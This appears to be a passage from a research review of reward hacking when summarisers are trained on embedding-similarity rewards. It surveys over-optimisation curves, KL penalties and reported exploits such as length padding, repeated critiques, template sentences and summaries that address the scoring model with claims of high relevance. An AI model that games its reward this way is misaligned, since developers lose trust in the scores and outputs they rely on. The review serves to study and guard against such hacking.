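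They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 for 100 draws and 6.6 for 2,048. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data raised the gold score. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance.

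They attribute the downturn mainly to the shift in outputs. In their example, longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so the model keeps rewarding length even where it no longer helps. An embedding reward could fail in the same way if high similarity indicates good coverage in ordinary summaries but repetition of central terms in heavily optimised ones.

KL distance is a poor scale for comparing methods, though, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N for the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N and PPO summaries were similar in quality when their average rewards were equal.

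### Later work on the shape of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4 was the judge. Correcting for length did not remove the downturn in quality and may have made it worse.

Noise in the human labels can make quality peak earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Quality began to fall beyond 16 draws.

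True quality can rise and then fall as the reward is optimised harder, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically that it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In training runs, the result depends on the model and the algorithm. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters showed sustained reward hacking under GRPO but none under an older method, A2C. With Gemma 2, the clear failure came under A2C, where the reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell. Qwen3-4B improved steadily under GRPO. One successful run with an embedding reward is therefore weak evidence that the next model will avoid reward hacking.

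### No such curve for embedding rewards

No published study appears to plot human-judged quality against optimisation strength for a sentence-embedding reward. Nath and colleagues collected human ratings and Pappone and colleagues used language-model judges, each at only one strength. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) trained models to match the embeddings of a larger model's outputs and reports rising rewards and stable training on five tasks. It warns that generic or templated text could score well, but one cannot tell from the rising rewards whether that happened. The hill-climbing search by Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues comes closest to testing stronger optimisation. It reached higher rewards than their policy, but its compressions were often no better as judged by word overlap.

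Any prediction for embedding rewards therefore relies partly on results for other rewards. The calculations with a correlation of 0.33 hold for any score. Quality is also likely to rise and then fall, since it did so with both ROUGE and learned rewards, which work very differently. The position of the peak does not transfer, because Gao and colleagues' α and β depend on the size and training data of reward models fitted to preferences, and an off-the-shelf encoder is not trained on preferences.

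The evidence is mixed on whether quality would peak as early under an embedding-similarity reward as under ROUGE. In Böhm and colleagues' data, cosine similarity agreed with people only slightly better than ROUGE did, which suggests a similarly early peak. But Gehrmann writes that semantic metrics significantly reduced reward hacking compared with word-overlap metrics, because policies could no longer raise their reward by producing the right words without fluent context.

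The effect of harder optimisation also depends on the text that summaries are compared with. If that text is a reference summary, choosing the most similar of enough samples would produce something close to the reference, so quality should eventually return to that of the references. Rewarding similarity to the source instead pushes summaries towards copying it, as far as the length limit allows.

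### What a KL penalty can do

If training with a KL penalty of weight β reached its optimum, each summary's final probability would be proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generation, derives from this that a right-or-wrong reward can make no output more than e^(1/β) times as probable as before. An output that the starting model could never produce would still have zero probability.

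For cosines, the limit depends on the gap between them. The flawed type in the example has a starting share of one in 1,000 and a cosine of 0.94. If every other summary scores 0.83, the flawed type's share at the optimum is 0.9 per cent with β = 0.05, 20 per cent with β = 0.02 and 98 per cent with β = 0.01. A strong enough penalty can therefore stop a rare exploit from becoming common, but it holds back an excellent summary just as much if that summary has the same cosine and starting probability.

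The same β restrains training far less under GRPO, because GRPO normalises the cosines first. When their standard deviation is 0.0224, a β of 0.04 equals about 0.0009 on the raw cosine scale, which is far too weak to limit the flawed type.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

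Laidlaw and colleagues report a clearer benefit, again with a larger reward model in place of people. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty gave 16.81, and a chi-squared penalty, which penalises very unusual outputs more heavily, gave 16.94. The penalties mainly prevented a collapse, since the improvement over the starting policy was small. Both penalised scores are for the best of several penalty weights, chosen using the larger model's scores. A developer with only a cosine-similarity reward would need human ratings to choose the weight.

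Cosine rewards do avoid one known failure of KL penalties. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the starting model and becoming no more useful. This cannot happen with a cosine reward, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The bound does not make the flawed type in the example any less harmful, because its cosine is only 0.94.

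*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different restraint, a penalty on large gradients. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy hardly change the reward. It achieved a higher GPT-judged win rate than a KL penalty. The paper does not show that the method avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong. Vague summaries could form such a region if an encoder gives all of them similarly high scores.

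Another option is to average several rewards. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced hacking without eliminating it. An ensemble of encoders would still be open to hacking wherever its members share a fault, such as sensitivity to word overlap.

### Early stopping and mixed losses

Early stopping works only if something other than the reward shows when quality has peaked. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained translation models on BLEURT, a metric fitted to human scores, and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out sentences. On their smallest dataset, this check detected overfitting after 2,000 iterations. Human raters found that the trained models tended to convey the source more completely and accurately. But the check detects only overfitting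 to the training examples. If the reward has a fault, the policy can exploit it on new sentences too, and the held-out reward will keep rising.

When a loss combines a reward with likelihood, the right weight for likelihood depends on the length of training. Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021), in *RewardsOfSum*, combined a ROUGE-L reward with the likelihood loss. On CNN/DailyMail, after brief training on 1,000 examples, ROUGE-1 was 40.30 with 10 per cent of the weight on likelihood and 40.98 with 90 per cent. After training on the full dataset, it was 3.50 with 10 per cent and 35.56 with 90 per cent.

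The collapse to 3.50 is not over-optimisation, because ROUGE, which the reward used, collapsed too. It shows that the likelihood loss can stabilise training, which is different from preventing a policy from exploiting its reward. Parnell and colleagues ran each setting once and chose the weights by ROUGE, so the experiment cannot show which weight people would prefer.

### The missing experiment

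Best-of-N sampling would be the cheapest way to measure the missing curve of quality against optimisation. Researchers could draw 2,048 summaries for each of 400 documents from one current model, under a fixed length limit, and score them all with three encoders of different origins, plus ROUGE and a learned reward for comparison. For each score, they would select the best of the first 2, 8, 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 summaries. Raters would compare each selected summary with a random one from the same model, without knowing which was which, and judge coverage, redundancy, accuracy and overall quality separately.

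Testing five scores at six optimisation strengths, with 400 comparisons at each point, would take 12,000 comparisons, less than a fifth of the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues released. Four hundred comparisons per point are enough to detect a fall in preference from 60 to 50 per cent about four times in five. Detecting a fall from 60 to 55 per cent would take about 1,500 per point. Similarity to the reference and similarity to the source need separate curves, so testing both would add three scores.

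In a second stage, researchers would train policies with GRPO on the same rewards, using several random seeds and KL penalties, and have people rate checkpoints throughout training. They should compare these checkpoints with best-of-N summaries at the same average reward, because KL distance is a misleading basis for comparing different methods. They should also score every selected summary with the encoders that were not used to select it. If those scores stop rising at about the point where human ratings peak, developers could use a second encoder to decide when to stop optimising. If the scores keep rising past that point, the encoders share the same fault, and only human ratings or a different kind of check will detect it.

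## Reward hacking reported from training runs

The best available clues to what a policy would exploit come from developers who noticed problems in their own training runs. For summarisers trained on a sentence-embedding reward, no published study appears to identify an exploit, explain its cause and test a repair. Two experiments come close. In one, sentence-shortening policies trained with few samples often just copied the opening words, but this raised the reward only a little. In the other, Nath and colleagues' policies wrote answers about twice as long as the references, but the researchers did not test whether the extra length caused the rise in reward.

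The lack of reported reward hacking is weak evidence that these rewards are safe. Most policies were trained only briefly or with tight length control. Hyun and colleagues, for instance, put the desired number of words at the start of every input. Few researchers looked for exploits, although Li, Xu and colleagues did check for topic-word stuffing and found none.

The nearest case with an embedding reward comes from free text generation, where the model has no input to summarise. *BERT as a Teacher* (2020) rewarded a model for text whose BERT embeddings resembled those of a training corpus. Automatic scores suggested an improvement over likelihood training, but manual inspection showed that many outputs followed a few templates, often lines of dialogue such as "jacques, i'll kill him". The paper attributes this to the training algorithm, REINFORCE, of which the self-critical method is a variant.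 A summariser has less opportunity to reuse templates, because each article gives it a different text to match.

Reward hacking requires the reward to rise, so poor results alone don't show it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct texts from a language model's internal activations, using pairs of reconstructions with high and low BERTScore. Training hardly changed BERTScore and slightly lowered the scores for gist and detail, so BERTScore was a poor training signal here, but it wasn't hacked.

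All the detailed reports therefore involve other rewards or other tasks.

### Length

*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the task most like ordinary summarisation. Researchers at LinkedIn trained a small language model to summarise a member's profile and job searches. A larger, frozen model read each summary and predicted whether the member would apply for a particular job, and the small model was rewarded when the prediction was right. The summaries lengthened so quickly that the researchers stopped the run early. Their explanation is that longer text is more likely to contain something that sways the prediction.

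Asking in the prompt for two or three sentences slowed the growth in length but did not stop it. Length settled at around 150 tokens after a penalty of 0.00001 × (length − 150)² was added for summaries over 150 tokens. The penalty is only 0.001 at 160 tokens, but 0.1 at 250 and 0.9 at 450.

Some summaries also contained text aimed at the model that scored them, such as "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high". Arora and colleagues had noticed that unsupported additions usually came in a new paragraph, so they gave a reward of −1 to any summary with more than one paragraph. The summary quoted here has only one, so the penalty would not apply to it. This exploit probably would not transfer to a cosine reward, because an encoder does not respond to arguments about what score to give.

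The paper also compares a binary reward, which marked each output right or wrong, with one graded by the scoring model's confidence. The graded reward was more prone to hacking: the policy trained on it wrote summaries that concentrated on recent job activity and left out most of the profile. A language-model judge, whose scores human annotators checked, rated these summaries at 84.7 per cent for accuracy and 75 per cent for conciseness, compared with 89.5 and 94 per cent for the binary reward. A graded reward gives the policy more feedback, but it also rewards small changes that merely raise the scoring model's confidence.

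*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem from TikTok, where a language model rewrites search queries using the last video the person watched. Its reward is high when the search engine's relevance model matches the new query to videos people clicked and not to videos they ignored. Over several weeks, the rewrites grew longer and a larger share reached the 30-token limit, while the reward kept improving. Automatic monitors of both length and that share flagged the change.

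Inspection showed that the policy was adding hedging clauses that named several things the person might be looking for. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores for shared words, and clicked videos usually cover more intents than ignored ones, so the extra clauses raised the score on balance. The relevance model also processed only the first 30 tokens, so running past that limit was not penalised. A summariser might exploit a source-based cosine in the same way, by naming every topic in the document without saying anything about them.

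The fix is a penalty that multiplies the reward by (25/length)^0.05 for rewrites of more than 25 tokens, and by 0.98 if the token limit cut the text off. Together these lower the reward by only 2.9 per cent at the limit. Wen and colleagues trained two models on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without. The penalty reduced average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites reaching the limit from 82 to 38 per cent. Relevance to clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394.

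Such a small penalty can work because training compares the best and worst of 30 rewrites. It should also work with GRPO. Taking 2.9 per cent off a cosine of 0.84 lowers it by 0.024, enough to change its rank among four summaries whose scores are 0.02 apart.

In the third case, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a model to criticise two answers and then choose the better one. At first they rewarded recall, the share of a human critic's points that the model also made, and used another language model to match the points. The trained model learned to cover more points by writing far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell.

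Recall had looked like a good choice before training. On 49 critiques the researchers had labelled as sound or unsound, the best matching model classified 46 correctly using recall and 42 using F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. But those critiques came from models that had not yet trained on the reward, so none had been padded to raise it.

### Repetition

Wang and colleagues switched to F1 so that irrelevant critiques would lower the reward, but the change led to a new exploit. Late in a longer run, the policy repeated identical critiques and its responses became extremely long. The similarity reward rose while the reward for choosing the better answer fell.

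Wang and colleagues do not explain why repetition increased the reward, but it likely did so by raising precision, if the matching model counted each copy separately. Suppose the human critic makes two points and the model being trained makes three, of which one matches. Recall is 1/2, precision is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40. If the model states the matching point four more times, precision rises to 5/7 and F1 to 0.59. Wang and colleagues gave the similarity reward only when F1 exceeded 0.5, so in this example the copies would raise it from zero to the full amount.

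Best-match rewards for summaries have the same weakness. In the bridge example, a summary with one sentence about the bridge and one off-topic sentence scores 0.60. Repeating the bridge sentence raises precision from 1/2 to 2/3 and the score to 0.71. Repeating a sentence raises the score whenever that sentence matches better than the summary's average, and has no effect when all the sentences match equally well.

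For their next fix, Wang and colleagues instructed the matching model to check first for repeated arguments, but they give no before-and-after figures. An encoder cannot take instructions, so an embedding reward would need a separate repetition penalty.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured a milder effect in story writing. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on rubric scores raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58 and left stray symbols in the middle of sentences. The paper's method, which compares stories in pairs and uses a training curriculum, lowered repetition to 7.52.

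A fluency reward may make repetition worse. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) took good texts and added copies of their last four words. The repetitive versions scored higher on several metrics based on language-model probabilities, including BARTScore. Each copy makes the next one more predictable, and these metrics give predictable text higher scores.

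### Copying and stock sentences

*The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) reports the widest range of exploits in summarisation itself. The method blanks out 15 distinctive words wherever they appear in a news article, and a frozen BERT model predicts the missing words using the summary. The coverage score is the share of blanks BERT fills correctly with the summary, minus the share it fills correctly without one. The reward is five times the coverage score plus a fluency score from a language model.

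During the first two days of a ten-day run, the policy learned to copy from the article, which earned high scores for both coverage and fluency. Coverage then rose further while fluency stayed about the same. Copying decreased, but in the version trained to write 45-word summaries, the copied stretches still averaged 7.8 words, compared with 4.2 in human-written summaries.

The policy also repeated phrases and reached the length limit mid-sentence. At one stage it wrote only sentences of the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling the slots with names and keywords from the article. Many of these sentences were false but still received some reward, because they contained the right words for the BERT model to fill the blanks, even when they related those words incorrectly. Encoders whose embeddings barely change when roles are swapped could reward the same kind of sentence.

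Laban and colleagues added three rules, each with a penalty of 2:

- The summary must not repeat any three-word sequence.
- It must end with the end-of-text marker.
- No word may appear in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries.

The finished 45-word system averages a reward of about 2.65, so breaking one rule removes three quarters of that reward. In the final models, 2 per cent of summaries broke the first rule, 5 per cent the second and 2.5 per cent the third.

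The rules do not check facts. Laban read 200 summaries from each of three systems without knowing which system had written them, and found false information in 24 per cent of those from the Summary Loop, compared with 11 and 31 per cent for the two systems trained on human-written summaries. One Summary Loop summary states that British couples are opting for religious ceremonies, although the article reports that these have fallen out of favour.

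The rules also don't stop a policy from restating a fact in slightly different words. Another published summary says three times that the singer Bobby Brown's daughter was, or was going to be, awake, but it never repeats a three-word sequence when punctuation is ignored.

### Near-synonyms

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained to list the emotions a person shows in a video was producing long lists of redundant emotion words. The reward compares each list with human labels using emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotions. Extra synonyms do not affect this score, and each new word is another chance to match a label. An earlier paper on the same project, *AffectGPT-R1* (2026), reports removing the KL penalty because it held back performance, so nothing in the objective kept the policy close to its starting model.

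Each of the three penalties tested applies a multiplier to the reward when the model lists more words (n) than there are labels (m). The table shows the multipliers for six words and three labels, followed by the scores on the emotion test.

| Penalty | Multiplier | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |

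All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, but the strictest also caused what Lian and colleagues call reward degradation. The test could not have revealed the exploit, because it uses the same emotion wheels as the reward and gives the highest score to the model with no penalty. The logarithmic penalty was meant to be the mildest, but when there is only one label, a second word reduces the reward to zero, because log 1 is zero, whereas the other two penalties halve it.

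The closest match in summarisation is the redundant headline "wins victory", for which BERTScore fell by only 0.15 points. One headline does not show that the policy was drifting towards near-synonyms.

### Lost tone, language and detail

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' summaries had less emotional tone after training on a learned reward. With a KL weight of 0.1, the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores fell from 0.210 to 0.121. Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and rated emotional expression at 2.1 on average after training, against 3.4 before.

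It is uncertain why training suppressed emotional words. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute about 82 per cent of the suppression to the KL penalty, but in their table the positive and negative shares for each part of the objective add up to 1. The figure therefore appears to mean that 82 per cent of the penalty's own effect was negative, which does not show how much of the total suppression the penalty caused. The researchers also found that stronger KL penalties made the summaries more neutral, which is odd because the penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model, whose summaries were more emotional.

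Relaxing the penalty for emotional words brought the variance back up to 0.158. The earlier drop may have been a side effect of training rather than an exploit of the reward. But a similarity reward would do little to prevent it, because similarity scores tracked sentiment poorly in the restaurant reviews.

*Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) reports that a model that summarised job descriptions tended to write in English even when the original was in another language. The paper attributes this to an English prompt and a reward model trained on English descriptions. An embedding-similarity reward that uses a multilingual encoder could have the same effect, because a summary and its translation would have similar vectors and so receive similar scores.

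So far, vague summaries are only a prediction from the formulas. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies the baseline subtraction of Pappone and colleagues to statements of group consensus, using the average embedding of 3,000 statements as the baseline. The resulting rewards are spread smoothly between 0 and 1, but this does not show that the statements became more specific.

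### Observed and predicted exploits

The table separates what researchers have seen from what the formulas and encoder tests predict.

| What the policy exploits | Seen with other rewards or tasks | Evidence for embedding rewards in summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Member summaries, search queries, critiques | Answers twice the reference length, cause untested |
| Repetition | Critiques, stories, Summary Loop | Predicted by formulas |
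| Vague central statements | Templates in free text generation, a loose parallel | Predicted by formulas |
| Copying | Summary Loop, early in training | Opening words copied in sentence shortening; full copies only predicted |
| Near-synonyms | Emotion labels | One redundant headline, with BERTScore |
| Wrong facts in familiar wording | Summary Loop | Single examples and encoder tests, no reported drift |

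### What to monitor

Output length and the share of outputs cut off at the length limit are the easiest signs to track, and they revealed the problem in TikTok's search system. Wen and colleagues now deploy a retrained model only if its reward measures improve and its output length, cut-off rate and two measures of word probabilities stay within set ranges. Over five months they trained 20 candidates and rejected four, three of which would have passed a check based on reward alone.

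*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) measures repeated phrases with a repeat score. The score is 1 minus the fraction of two-word sequences that are distinct, or the same figure for three-word sequences, whichever is higher. "The bridge is closed the bridge is closed" has seven two-word sequences, of which four are distinct, so it scores 3/7, or 0.43. "The bridge is closed and nobody can cross it" scores zero, even though it repeats itself in meaning.

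Copied spans need a separate measure, such as the average length of the passages a summary shares with its source. Checking summaries one at a time misses templates, which are wordings repeated across summaries. Laban and colleagues' count of words by position finds some templates, but it can miss one when a sentence starts with a two-word name instead of a one-word name, because every later word shifts by one position. Counting common phrases across summaries of different articles would catch more.

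To compare the reward with a second encoder's score, a developer can express each in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores. A gap that widens during training is a warning sign of reward hacking. Because encoders can share faults, people also need to read summaries from several checkpoints, mixed with some from the starting model, without being told which model wrote each one. Reading 59 summaries gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 5 per cent of them, and a fault that affects 2 per cent requires reading 149 for the same chance.

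### Side effects of the repairs

A hard length limit, like the change from recall to F1, is a repair with side effects. It controls cost, but in TikTok's system it also left the extra text unscored, and in the Summary Loop it encouraged unfinished sentences. Both teams then had to penalise summaries or queries that reached the limit. A developer using an embedding reward should check whether the encoder truncates its input, because text past the cutoff has no effect on the cosine.

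The milder length penalties led to no new exploit in these reports. Zhang, Li and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token in a summary of an agent's work, which also discourages padding below the length limit. With an embedding reward, if this penalty is too small, the policy can keep padding, and if it is too large, the policy gains by dropping a fact whose removal hardly changes the cosine similarity.

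## Comparisons with rewards learned from human judgements

Developers can add length penalties and repetition rules to correct faults in an embedding-similarity reward, but the similarity score is still not fitted to human judgements of summaries. They can instead collect human ratings of summaries, train a model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as the reward.

### A network trained on 2,500 ratings

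Böhm and colleagues took this approach with the same ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries that they had used to test the fixed scores. Their most accurate version was the small network that takes BERT's embeddings and outputs a score, r. They trained only this network, partly because the dataset was too small to retrain BERT.

The network learns from pairs of summaries of the same article. The formula for the probability that people prefer summary i to summary j is

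P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

Scores of 1.2 and 0.7 give a probability of 0.62 that people rate summary i higher. If they did, training widens the gap between the scores, which moves the probability towards 1. Each article has five summaries and therefore ten pairs, so 500 articles supply up to 5,000 comparisons.

The learned score had a Spearman correlation of 0.505 with human ratings held out from training, compared with at most 0.33 for the fixed cosines. Of the summaries it marked as good, 56 per cent met the human standard, against 44 per cent for the BERT cosine. Unlike the cosines, it gave the best-rated summaries higher scores than the rest. It also needs no reference summary. But the held-out summaries came from the same four systems as the training summaries, so the network may have learned those systems' typical faults.

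### Human tests of the trained summarisers

Böhm and colleagues then used the score to train ExtAbsRL, a summariser in which one network selects sentences and another rewrites them. Reinforcement learning trains only the selector. The original version rewards the selector mainly with ROUGE-L, and the new version rewards it for each sentence it adds, using the resulting change in the learned score. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3.

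| Reward | Average rating | Articles with the higher rating | Summaries with redundant sentences | ROUGE-1 (full test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 1.75 | 3 | 6 | 40.9 |
| Learned | 2.20 | 15 | 2 | 39.2 |

People gave higher ratings to the summaries with the lower ROUGE, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0057). Redundancy fell from six to two in 20 articles, but this could easily be chance. The new version also had to stop adding sentences at 1.2 times the reference's length, which may have prevented some repetition.

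Better sentence selection could not correct the rewriting network's errors. One article reports that the boxer Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent Mayweather was late for a workout, but the summary attributes the promise to Mayweather.

In a second test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles, with every summary made only of sentences copied from its article. A system trained on the learned reward averaged 2.52, compared with 2.27 for Refresh, which was trained on ROUGE, and 1.66 for ExtAbsRL without its rewriting network. This comparison is weaker evidence about the reward, because the systems differ in design. The system trained on the learned reward also received a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected, an amount the researchers chose by reading trial summaries.

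Neither test included a summariser trained on plain cosine similarity. The results show that a learned reward can beat ROUGE, but its advantage over an embedding reward is only inferred from the correlations.

### The same reward on sets of ten articles

On the multi-document TAC summaries, the learned reward correlated far more weakly with human scores than even the cosine between word-count vectors did. Gao and colleagues measured a Pearson correlation for the learned reward of 0.022 on TAC-2008 and 0.075 on TAC-2009.

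They attribute the failure to the reward having been designed for single documents. But the human scores also measured something different. The original raters judged overall quality, so a network could predict their ratings partly by detecting clumsy or repetitive sentences, whereas the TAC scores measure only coverage. The encoder may also have contributed, since the plain BERT cosine had almost no relation to coverage on TAC-2008 either.

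A learned scorer can transfer to a different kind of text when the change is smaller. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) trained a lightweight evaluator on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. The evaluator writes short explanations of a summary's accuracy, coherence and coverage before scoring each. Its ratings of accuracy correlated better with people's ratings than those of much larger models did, including the 120-billion-parameter model that wrote its training explanations.

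### PrefBERT

Li, Chang and colleagues built PrefBERT for use with GRPO. It is a 150-million-parameter encoder that, like a cross-encoder, takes a reference answer and a generated answer together as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5, which they describe as human ratings. Each rating s is rescaled to a target of (s − 1)/4, so a 4 becomes 0.75, and the training loss is the squared error between the output and this target.

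They then trained the same language models with four different rewards. One was a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, which had learned from 80,000 preference pairs and reads no reference. The task was answering questions and following instructions, not summarising. GPT-4 graded the answers to the full test set, and four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing which model had written them. These are the results for a policy with 3 billion parameters:

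| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

The policy trained on the general reward model clearly hacked its learned reward. Its answers had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens by step 60 of training. GPT-4 rated these long answers the highest of the five policies, so a developer relying on its ratings would have chosen the policy that human raters put last.

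The published human ratings for PrefBERT are inconsistent. Its averages on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, so its overall average cannot be 3.36, the figure that makes its lead look tiny. If each dataset counts equally, PrefBERT scores 3.55 and ROUGE-L 3.20. Some of this lead may come from formatting. The PrefBERT policy used markdown in 81 per cent of its answers, against 29 per cent before training, and the raters often noted that such answers were easier to read.

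Li, Chang and colleagues suggest that BERTScore and ROUGE-L gave too weak a signal, because these rewards hardly rose during training. But under GRPO, a narrow range of rewards need not weaken the updates. Another explanation is that the model probably wrote better answers than the references before any training, since supervised training on the references lowered the rating GPT-4 gave it from 3.59 to 2.59. PrefBERT also takes the reference as input, but because it is trained on ratings, it can learn to reward qualities other than similarity. The experiment did not test cosine similarity between sentence embeddings as a reward.

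### Simple scores with strong references

With good references, a simple score can come close to a learned reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared scores with people's choices between two chatbot answers. BLEU matched people's choices 74.2 per cent of the time with five references written by other language models. A learned reward with 8 billion parameters matched them 76.7 per cent of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matched them 65.1 per cent of the time. With a single reference from a very weak model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9 per cent. BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when both used one strong reference.

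They then trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with GRPO. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward and to 45.9 with the learned reward. In further runs, BERTScore performed about as well as BLEU. Two of the authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU and learned-reward policies. The first judged the BLEU policy's answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of pairs. The second did so in 52.5 per cent and preferred the other policy's answer in the remaining 47.5 per cent.

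This policy started from a model without instruction training, so it had much more to learn from its references than the policy in the PrefBERT experiment. That may be why simple rewards helped here and did so little there. For summarisation, they could help or do little, depending on whether the references are better than the policy's own summaries.

### Language models as judges

Detailed human feedback is expensive. Song and colleagues cite a project that spent more than $30,000 on feedback for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. They instead used versions of the language model Llama 3 to grade 125,000 summaries. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse summaries without a separate reward model.

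The most detailed judge checked every summary sentence against the document and checked whether the summary included each key fact from the reference. Completeness is the share of key facts that a summary covers, and conciseness is the share of its sentences that match a key fact. Human annotators evaluated the trained models on 70 documents.

| Feedback used in training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
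|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| Small judge, one overall grade | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
| Large judge, one overall grade | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| Large judge, sentence and fact checks | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |

Here human annotators measured coverage separately, and detailed feedback raised it by 0.06. The small judge was the same model as the untrained summariser, and its feedback made the summaries less faithful. The conciseness figures do not measure redundancy, because a sentence that repeats a key fact still matches that fact. A summary that stated one key fact five times would score 1 for conciseness.

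Training on one quality can damage another. When Song and colleagues trained on only the conciseness grades, completeness fell by 0.09 in the automatic evaluation. They also fitted a reward model to the judge's grades and trained with PPO, which gave an average automatic score of 0.619, compared with 0.632 without training and 0.735 with DPO. The PPO set-up differed in other ways, but good grades did not guarantee a good learned reward.

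Unlike an encoder, a judge model can follow a definition of redundancy. Arora and colleagues instructed their judge to mark sentences or clauses that add nothing materially new. GPT-4o-mini agreed well with the human redundancy ratings in Altemeyer and colleagues' study.

Judges are less reliable at checking facts. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were attributable to their source articles, using 7,793 examples from the multilingual benchmark SEAHORSE. Their answers had correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with human answers, compared with 0.59 for a model trained on the benchmark's own human ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89 per cent of examples, while human raters agreed on 73 per cent. Two judges can therefore share faults, as two encoders can, so adding a second judge may correct little.

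Style also affects language-model judges' grades. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), both people and language-model judges found human-written summaries more informative than those of current models, but the judges partly favoured the models' summaries on coherence and conciseness. Used as a reward, such a judge could favour polish over content. In Pappone and colleagues' experiment, the judge reward performed worse than the embedding reward, and its results varied visibly more from run to run.

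### Rebuilding hidden text from the summary

A judge does not have to grade the summary itself. In *SUMONE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues had it grade a frozen model's attempt to rebuild hidden parts of an agent's history from the summary. The reward is

R = average of (recall + precision) − 0.1 × (summary length / maximum length)

where recall and precision measure how completely and how accurately the model rebuilds each hidden block. With a recall of 0.6, a precision of 0.7 and a summary at half the maximum length, the reward is 1.25.

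The reconstruction reward was compared with a reward from a judge that graded summaries directly, using the same training data, amount of training and length penalty. Agents scored 0.07 lower on web searches and 0.05 lower on software repairs with direct grading than with the reconstruction reward. On a separate memory test, the model trained with the reconstruction reward scored 0.47, the model trained with direct grading scored 0.36 and the untrained model scored 0.43. On the questions about updated facts, however, direct grading did better than the reconstruction reward, with a score of 0.71 against 0.43.

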